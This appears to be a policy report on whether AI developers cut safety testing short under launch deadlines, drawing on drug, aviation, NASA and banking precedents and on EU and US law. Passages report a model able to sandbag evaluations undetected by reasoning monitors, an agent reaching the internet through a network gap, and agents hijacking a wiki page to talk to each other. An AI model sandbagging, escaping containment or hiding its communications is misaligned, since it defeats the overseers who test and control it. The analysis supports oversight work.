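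- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguard that is clearly better if the cost is comparable, but it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

Deadline pressure is probably worst when several companies are closely matched and one of them is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers that situation, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not all of its competitors are careful. Anthropic also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a promise applies.

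OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its requirements after a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. Besides meeting the conditions on overall risk and public acknowledgment, OpenAI must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents the companies from endlessly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since they cannot both be the stricter one. But it still allows a large reduction. If a rival's safeguards blocked 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's blocked 95%, OpenAI could drop to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it met that condition, perhaps in the weeks after the rival's launch.

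OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of this clause. The April 2025 update that introduced it also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers, so the framework no longer required persuasion tests. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who welcomed the update overall but said OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Removing a category of danger saves more testing time than rushing any single test, and it leaves no unfinished evaluation for critics to object to.

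### Astra's delay

Astra is the best-documented case of a capability evaluation delaying a developer's work. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold.

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public when OpenAI announced further pauses, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

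OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that running the monitored models took roughly 20% more computing power. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first, so the pause was less likely to delay the testing it was meant to allow.

The evaluation caused only some of that summer's delays. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. The company has given both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay the evaluation alone caused.

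The launch delay is also hard to measure, because OpenAI had not published a date. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the warning, but might have needed some of that time anyway. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, and reported that OpenAI still expected to release the model eventually.

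OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. When OpenAI launched Astra, the model could still underperform on evaluations without the monitors detecting it when testers pushed it to evade them. OpenAI also found that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than the previous model did. OpenAI released Astra partly because it broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary alignment tests.

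This weakness does not undermine the finding that Astra had reached the Critical level, since a model can't use sandbagging to fake an ability it lacks. It matters more for the areas where OpenAI concluded that Astra was below a threshold, and for later models that OpenAI may want to clear by arguing that they lack dangerous abilities.

### A finished model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI gave up more when it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal that the company had been aiming for an October launch. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The news came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), when a company would normally want something new to show.

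Alignment tests, not a capability evaluation, prompted the decision, and no published rule clearly required OpenAI to cancel. OpenAI had not announced a pass mark for these tests. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes its only explanation, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The case is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders will sometimes give up a launch, but much weaker evidence that its rules would make less willing leaders do the same.

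Several academics made a similar point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process, and that outsiders need a way to learn how the company made them. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said that OpenAI was right to hold the model back, but that the information it had released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

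The cancellation probably hurt OpenAI less than it seemed to. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, only 50 days later. A company that releases a new model every month or two loses less by skipping one than a company with a single big launch each year. But the fast schedule also leaves less time to test each model.

### Delays that began elsewhere

On September 20, an agent that OpenAI was training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's network filtering. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was fixed and done more security testing.

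OpenAI then had groups of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1 (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause was the company's second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

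The pause stopped evaluations as well as training. If a company suspends testing for 11 days but keeps its launch date, testers have 11 fewer days to do their work, so a safety pause can make deadline pressure worse.

Anthropic's delay came from a wider decision about how fast to develop AI. In November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Three months earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to slow down. The extra weeks may help testers prepare, but they don't guarantee more time with the finished model.

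In July 2025, OpenAI indefinitely postponed its open-weight model, which is the closest thing to a protected testing period. According to OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. Altman pointed out that nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public. OpenAI released the model, gpt-oss, on August 5. It had not announced a bad result or an incident, so it seems to have delayed the release only because the testing was unfinished.

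Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to customers cleared by the US government, after a request from the Trump administration. Because the government prompted this delay, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI keeps its own rules.

| Delay | What prompted it | What had to wait | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
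| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Unfinished safety testing | Release | About three and a half weeks |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Government request | Access for most customers | Not stated |
| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, with evidence about Astra adding to the concern | Some advanced training | Two weeks; longer for the largest run |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Capability evaluation | Internal work below the new security standard, and parts of the release | Up to 27 days |
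| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | Agent reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Alignment tests | Release | Canceled |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Wider decision on security and alignment | Training | At least six weeks |

Only one of these delays clearly followed from a capability evaluation, and that evaluation produced an alarming result, which is easier to act on than an unfinished test. OpenAI's open-weight model is the only example in which a company appears to have delayed a release just to give its testers more time, and OpenAI could not have withdrawn that model after release.

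### Anthropic's yearly compliance review

An outside reviewer could find breaches that nobody has leaked. Anthropic promises to have a third party review about once a year whether it has followed the main procedural commitments in its policy. The 2024 version of the policy contained the same promise, so about two reviews should have been due by December 2026. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of any, and its policy does not require it to.

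The review covers procedure, not "substantive outcomes". A reviewer might therefore confirm that the RSO approved a release but not check whether the tests behind it had enough time. The review would still be useful, because it should catch a missing approval, which is the kind of breach that occurred with Bing.

For now, the public mostly depends on Anthropic's own account of its compliance. GovAI makes a similar complaint about the company's newer transparency measures, under which Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. Publishing a short summary of each compliance review would help and would take little effort. The summary could name the reviewer, list the commitments checked and describe any breaches.

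### What the public doesn't see

The public learned of most of these delays because OpenAI or Anthropic announced or confirmed them. A delay costs money, but it can also impress customers, regulators and future employees, so a company has some reason to publicize it. Breaches usually become public in other ways. Kokotajlo described the Bing tests after he left OpenAI. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had no safety reports at launch, and the Midas Project could compare documents that OpenAI had already published. Anthropic's 2024 account is the only case here in which a company reported its own breach. If a team stops a test two days early, outsiders may see no sign of it.

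Public reports can make a company seem to follow its safety rules more often than it does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company faces 20 launches in which following a safety rule would mean a delay. It follows the rule 6 times and breaks it 14 times. If it announces half of its delays and one in ten breaches becomes known, the public will hear of 3 delays and 1.4 breaches on average. The company will seem to have followed its rule about 68% of the time, although it did so only 30% of the time.

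Even a company that discloses a lot can leave some incidents undisclosed. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes how OpenAI's agents took over a wiki page to communicate with each other. OpenAI did not disclose this while it was dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, and it is now working on rules for disclosing such incidents. Reuters reports that the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, but the public knows the details of only a few cases.

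Good behavior can also go unseen. If a product team allows enough time for testing from the start, or quietly delays a launch by a week, there is no news story. A rule that works well may leave little public evidence, because people plan for it and never come close to breaking it.

Counting alleged breaches would make companies with vague rules look better than those with detailed ones, because critics have fewer specific promises to check. When xAI released Grok 4, for example, it had published only a draft of its safety framework, so it had fewer specific promises to break than OpenAI did. For a fair comparison, an auditor would have to examine every major launch over a year or two, including the uneventful ones.

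## What happened in other industries under deadline pressure?

Deadlines have changed safety decisions in industries with much longer records than AI. US drug reviewers approve unusually many drugs in the last weeks before a deadline, and those drugs may cause more problems later than others. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, managers held to tight schedules while staff raised concerns. Banks with powerful risk officers came through the 2008 financial crisis better than others, but perhaps only because cautious banks were more likely to appoint such officers.

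The drug studies come closest to measuring the effect of a deadline, because hundreds of drugs went through the same process and researchers could see what happened to each one afterwards.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target review times of 12 months for an ordinary new drug (after 1997, 10 months) and six months for a priority drug, one that promised an important improvement. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) points out that missing the targets could have cost the FDA tens of millions of dollars in fees.

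The targets clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Among priority drugs still under review, the approval rate in the sixth month was about eight times the rate in the fourth, and by the eighth month it had fallen to just over a twelfth of its sixth-month level. When the target for ordinary drugs moved from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved too. Before the targets existed, approvals did not cluster around these months.

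It is harder to tell whether the hurried approvals were worse. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared how many drugs approved shortly before a deadline, and how many approved at other times, later had a severe safety problem. The study defined a severe problem as the drug leaving the market for safety reasons or the FDA adding a boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

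Carpenter's team first reported severe problems in 14% of drugs that the FDA approved soon before its deadlines and 3% of other drugs. The FDA then found mistakes in the team's data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

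These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If the near-deadline drugs had been as safe as the rest, about 4 of them would have had severe problems. The finding therefore depends on roughly 9 drugs, which is why the two sides argued so hard over a few warnings.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues covered 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the last two months before their deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are very uncertain, with standard errors that imply a range of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and about 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

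The suspected mechanism is a rush at the end of the review, when the FDA settles the wording of the label and consults outside advisers. Some FDA staff complained of this rush in a 2003 government survey. A reviewer short of time could approve a useful drug without noticing that the label should warn against a particular dose or combination.

FDA economists still dispute the result. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations, and that the link disappears once they correct for both. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) then examined 219 drugs from the FDA's internal database in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*. By July 2016, 11 of the drugs had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received new boxed warnings.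 Approval close to the target date did not predict either outcome, as Mezher (2017) explains in *FDA Officials*.

The FDA and Carpenter each have an interest in defending their own work, whether the agency's reviews or his paper. A sample of 219 drugs could also easily miss a moderate effect. The bunching of approvals is well established, but it is only plausible that this caused harm.

### Approvals before the holidays

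Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying dates that were not legal deadlines. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.6% of drugs in December, more than double the average for other months. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose in the week before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had that effect elsewhere.

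Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in other months. The gap was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals came in December, which suggests that workload matters. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that regulators saved their most difficult cases for the end of the year or that companies timed their applications to arrive then.

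Reports of harm are a rough measure, since doctors report only some cases and widely used drugs generate more reports. Controlling for market size in the US data did not change the result. The US estimate for December is only marginally significant by itself, while the European estimate has stronger statistical support.

| Study | Drugs compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, as first published | Approved near a deadline or at other times | Severe problems in 14% and 3% |
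| The same study, corrected | 88 near a deadline, 226 others | Severe problems in 15% and 5% |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Odds of a boxed warning 3.27 times as high near a deadline |
| Schick, Miller and colleagues | 219 | No link with closeness to the deadline |
| Cohen and colleagues | US and EU approvals | About 20% more reports of harm for December approvals |

AI developers should probably expect the same bunching. Drug reviewers hurried even though they do not profit from a drug's sales and, in December, had no formal deadline. They rushed to approve applications, although rejecting an application would have finished the review just as fast. Evaluators at an AI company work for the seller, so they are likely to feel a stronger pull toward approval.

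Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which a drug approved in a rush before a deadline gets one more review after the deadline has passed. An AI developer could easily adopt this. If reviewers cleared a model in the last three days before a planned launch, the developer would delay the launch by a week and have someone review the evidence again. The developer could also publish how many days before each launch the reviewers reached their decision, so outsiders could see whether decisions cluster just before launch.

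### Boeing's delegated inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers approve designs and tests on its behalf. In 2021 Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,400 members. They represented the regulator, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions, so their position was a lot like that of an evaluator inside an AI company.

In November 2016, when certification of the 737 MAX was at its height, Boeing surveyed its employees who did certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. A whistleblower gave the results to Congress, and they appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing ran another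 survey in 2019 but did not release the full results. The response rate was 60%, compared with the usual 30–40%, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*.

In the FAA's own survey in the summer of 2021, about a third of the Boeing employees asked raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, as Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*. Aviación al Día (2021) gives the count as 11 out of 32. Even if the FAA picked the 32 at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 53%. But a fifth would still be a lot among people whose job is to refuse approval when something is wrong.

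The Senate Commerce Committee describes a worker named Kucera who had two conflicting duties, carrying out engine tests for the FAA and preparing the same engines to pass them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing employees had approved the final version of MCAS after a redesign made it significantly more dangerous. This is like testing an early checkpoint of an AI model and releasing a later one.

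The House committee's Democratic staff blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, its managers' lack of openness and the FAA's weak oversight. They also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020).

The committee found strong evidence of schedule pressure but much weaker evidence that it caused the crashes. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, urged Boeing in mid-2018 to halt production because workers were exhausted and quality was slipping. Boeing kept the same production rate. After the first crash he wrote to the chief executive and then to every member of the board, and the board never replied. But the committee found no evidence that the factory problems he described contributed to either crash.

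Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification followed the rules. If so, the rules allowed Boeing to rely on poor assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a failure. An AI developer could likewise run every test in its plan, on time and with honest staff, and still approve a dangerous model because the threat model was wrong.

### What changed at Boeing

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve the people who act on its behalf, and gives them FAA advisers they can talk to directly. It also prohibits supervisors at manufacturers of large airliners from interfering with these people's work.

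The law created an expert panel to check on the results, and the panel reported in February 2024. It credited Boeing with restructuring the management of these employees, which left fewer opportunities for interference, according to The Air Current. But it found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings used to decide who loses work in a downturn. Staff also doubted that the company's safety program would last.

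That report came weeks after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to investigators, bolts meant to hold the panel in place had been missing since repairs at Boeing's factory. The accident suggests that a company can fix one reporting line while similar problems persist elsewhere. It isn't evidence that the reform of delegated approvals failed, because it involved manufacturing.

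The direct penalties for pressuring delegated staff have been small. The FAA opened two investigations into possible undue pressure, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020). In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $6.6 million, about one hour of its 2020 revenue, for violations that included such pressure. The 20-month grounding of the MAX cost Boeing far more, but regulators imposed it because planes had crashed.

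Boeing's surveys may be the most useful practice for AI companies to copy. After every launch, a developer could ask its evaluators anonymously whether anyone had pressed them to shorten or drop a test, or to soften a result. The answers would be more credible if an outside group ran the survey and published the totals, since Boeing's 2016 results reached Congress only through a whistleblower. The panel's finding about salaries also supports taking evaluators' pay and promotion out of launch managers' control.

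### Columbia and the February date

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Synopsis* says that 13 board members and about 120 investigators spent nearly seven months on the case. They examined NASA's organization as well as the foam.

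NASA's leaders had committed to launching Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on February 19, 2004. The date had little technical basis, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called it an "artificial requirement" that created intense schedule pressure. The board wrote that the White House and Congress had put NASA "on probation" (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2003). The agency had to show it could keep to a schedule or risk losing part of the station.

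Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia accident board, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while the people working under them all said there was a lot (Cowing, 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An auditor who asks only an AI company's executives whether testers had enough time could get an equally misleading answer.

Foam had also come off during a launch in October 2002, and NASA kept flying. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of its wing, but managers did not get them. The board thought the Node 2 date might have influenced how managers handled both foam strikes, but did not claim to have proved this. NASA had tolerated foam losses for years before anyone set that date, so managers might have dismissed the danger anyway.

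### An authority outside the schedule

The board recommended a technical authority independent of the shuttle program. The authority would set technical standards, be the only body able to grant exceptions to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

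An AI company could give a similar body the power to approve any change to a test plan, decide whether a surprising result needs investigation, and confirm that testing is complete. These powers now mostly belong to management. The recommendation is stricter than separating evaluators from product teams, because a shuttle manager who wanted an exception would have had to get it from someone with no stake in the launch date.

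NASA gave the role to its chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists across the agency. It later reorganized the system around the engineering departments at its centers. The first big test of the new arrangement came in June 2006, before the shuttle's second flight after the accident. Chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor both recommended against launching because foam on part of the fuel tank might still come off.

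Michael Griffin, the NASA administrator, overruled Scolese and O'Connor. He argued that waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into less time before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. He accepted a risk to the vehicle, but argued that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, largely because the crew would have that refuge. The shuttle launched on July 4 and returned safely.

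NASA's new authority could object, but the administrator could still decide to launch. The process was much better than in 2003 because the objections were on record, Griffin had to explain his decision, and the crew had a fallback. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, in which the Safety Advisory Group recommends and the company's leadership decides. The danger is that a leader can cite the schedule as a reason to accept a risk, as Griffin partly did.

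It is tempting to treat the shuttle's later record as proof that the reforms worked, because NASA flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. But it had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been

(1 − 2/113)²² = 68%.

The reforms may have made the shuttle much safer, but its later safety record can't show that they did. Similarly, a year without a disaster can't show that an AI company's new testing rules made it safer.

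### Banks with powerful risk officers

Banks rarely face a single launch date, but their risk officers, like an AI company's safety officer, have to restrain colleagues whose work makes money. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) measured how much power these officers had at large US bank holding companies. Its index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

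Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better stock returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as a bank's average stock return over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The link with lower tail risk held from 1995 to 2010, not just during the crisis.

These results could reflect a bank's general caution more than the work of its risk officer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of banks are cautious and lose 5% in a crisis, while the other half are bold and lose 15%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones have a powerful risk officer, banks with such an officer will lose 7% on average and the others 13%. The officers would appear to cut losses nearly in half even though they had no effect.

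Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes any constant differences between banks. This doesn't account for changes within a bank. For example, a new chief executive who wants less risk may cut risky lending and promote the risk officer in the same year.

The risk officer's reporting line also seems to matter. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better in the crisis than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive, though the same doubt about cause applies.

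A bank can also bypass its risk staff by changing the limits they enforce. The court-appointed examiner who investigated Lehman Brothers' collapse found that the bank had exceeded its internal risk limits and raised its overall limit as it took on more risk. An AI developer does something similar by raising a capability threshold after a model reaches it.

For an AI developer, the bank studies mainly support giving the Responsible Scaling Officer, or equivalent, high rank, high pay and direct access to the board. These steps cost little, and the evidence suggests they don't hurt profits. But a company that appoints a powerful safety officer might have delayed a risky release anyway, so the same appointment at a reckless company could achieve much less.

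### Who could stop the work?

| Case | Who set the deadline | Who could stop the work | Could an outside body punish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug review | Congress, with targets agreed between the FDA and industry | The FDA, by withholding approval | The FDA risked losing fees if it was late, but not if it was careless |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, in competition with Airbus | Boeing's managers; the FAA and the staff acting for it | Yes, with fines or by grounding the plane |
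| Space shuttle | NASA's leaders, under pressure from the White House and Congress | Program managers and the administrator | No regulator, though Congress controlled the budget |
| Banks | No single date, but steady pressure for profit | The chief executive and board; sometimes the risk officer | Yes, bank regulators could restrict or fine them |

In all four cases someone had the formal authority to call a halt, so missing authority does not explain what went wrong. The drug studies suggest one reason people may not use that authority. A late decision is obvious immediately, while a bad approval may take years to come to light. Reviewers at an AI company face the same imbalance, because the whole company will notice a missed launch the same day.

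Outside bodies also tended to impose penalties only after visible harm. The FAA had the power to penalize undue pressure before the MAX crashed, but it grounded the plane only after the second crash. To protect AI testing from deadlines, an outside body will need to penalize skipped or shortened tests whether or not harm follows.

The shuttle is probably the closest match to AI, because NASA itself set the date, assessed the risk and decided whether to launch. Griffin's decision shows that separation within one organization can make disagreement visible and force the person in charge to answer it, but it did not stop the launch.

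### Where AI is different

AI products come out much faster than drugs or aircraft, so evaluators may always be close to a deadline. FDA reviewers could at least work through the early months of a review while the deadline was still far off.

AI evaluations are also less mature than clinical trials. The basic design of clinical trials has been stable for decades, and drug reviewers still disagree about what a hurried review misses. AI evaluators often have to build the test as well as run it, and newer models can make it obsolete within months. Time pressure should do more damage to AI evaluations because so much of the work is preparation and judgment.

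AI also has fewer visible failures to learn from. A plane crash leaves wreckage and a flight recorder, and doctors can report a drug's side effects to a public database, but if a model helps somebody plan an attack, investigators may never find out. Failures can also come too late to help. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first fatal crash, and most AI models are replaced within that time.

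Even a good database would fill slowly. The corrected drug comparison covered 314 drugs approved over 13 years. Five AI developers each releasing eight major models a year would need nearly eight years to produce as many cases, and the last models would have little in common with the first.

AI developers have an advantage over drug regulators, who have to wait for patients to get hurt, because evaluators can keep testing the exact version a developer released. If they did so after 20 launches, half of them rushed, the industry could learn within a year or two whether its deadlines cause evaluators to miss dangerous capabilities.

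## Can law make the safeguards binding?

Law can make the safeguards binding, and to some extent it already does. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and the EU requires developers to evaluate their most capable models. But as of December 2026, neither sets a fixed minimum testing time or has a rule written to protect an employee who blocks a release. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same gaps.

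### Four ways to make a promise enforceable

The lightest approach is to require developers to publish a framework and follow it. Developers still choose their own rules, but breaking them becomes illegal. Such a law can cover all five safeguards if the developer has included them in its framework. A court could enforce a promise of 28 days of testing, but could do little with a promise of "appropriate" testing.

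Lawmakers can instead prescribe how developers test. This works best for minimum testing periods, pre-registered plans and tests of the final checkpoint, because an inspector can check a date, a filed document or a hash. It works less well for separating evaluators from product teams, since a company can redraw its organization chart without changing who has influence.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model. No executive can override the regulator's veto, and the regulator can refuse any application that lacks the other four safeguards. But licensing also puts the regulator under deadline pressure, as the history of US drug review shows. If the law treats the regulator's missed deadline as approval, a developer could benefit from submitting a huge application late.

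Liability makes a company pay after its model causes harm. It can apply indirectly to any of the five safeguards, because a court deciding whether the company was careless can consider whether it cut its tests short. Liability is a weaker deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company can pay. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors in November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

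### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, which gives 20 business days as an example of adequate testing time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

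Under the Code, a developer must send a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, by the time the model goes on the market. The report has to justify the release and describe the access and resources that internal and external evaluators received, which should let the AI Office see how long the evaluators had.

A developer in a hurry can submit an interim report at launch and the full report up to 15 business days later, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The interim report must explain why the developer went ahead with the launch, but can leave out what the evaluators received. The AI Office might therefore not learn that a test was rushed until three weeks after customers started using the model.

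The Code also requires an external evaluation unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. A developer that starts looking late can more easily use the second exception, though the Code tells developers to start early.

Two of the other safeguards appear in the Code in a weaker form. Before they assess a particular model, developers must define in their frameworks what level of risk they will accept, which covers part of what a pre-registered plan would. The Code also lists independence for risk staff and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking among the signs of a healthy company culture, but it does not give anyone inside the company a veto.

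The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone many of the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have announced any fines under those powers.

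### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the idea behind the law, which is that developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including how much outside evaluators were involved. A gap like the 42 days between the launch of Grok 4 and its model card would probably now break the law. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

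SB 53 lets the developer decide most of the framework's content and change it later. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. A company could therefore drop its minimum testing period, launch the next day and explain the change a month later. Requiring notice before the change takes effect would close this gap.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks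 and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the rules apply | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Testing time | Adequate time, with an example of 20 business days, in a voluntary code | None set | None set |
| Final checkpoint | No explicit rule | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
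| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblowers | General EU protections, which cover the AI Act since August 2026 | Specific protection for some safety staff | General state labor law |

The EU's larger fines give a company more reason not to cut tests to meet a deadline. In an invented example, a company with $20 billion in revenue can earn an extra $50 million by cutting its tests and launching two weeks early. If it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying the largest fine, the expected fine for one violation is $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. Only the EU's expected fine exceeds the gain from launching early. Under California's law, the company might still worry about its reputation.

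### Protection for the person who says no

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, without retaliation. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous reporting channel. Critics say late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). A capability evaluator would probably qualify, but an engineer on the product team who saw a manager stop a test early might not.

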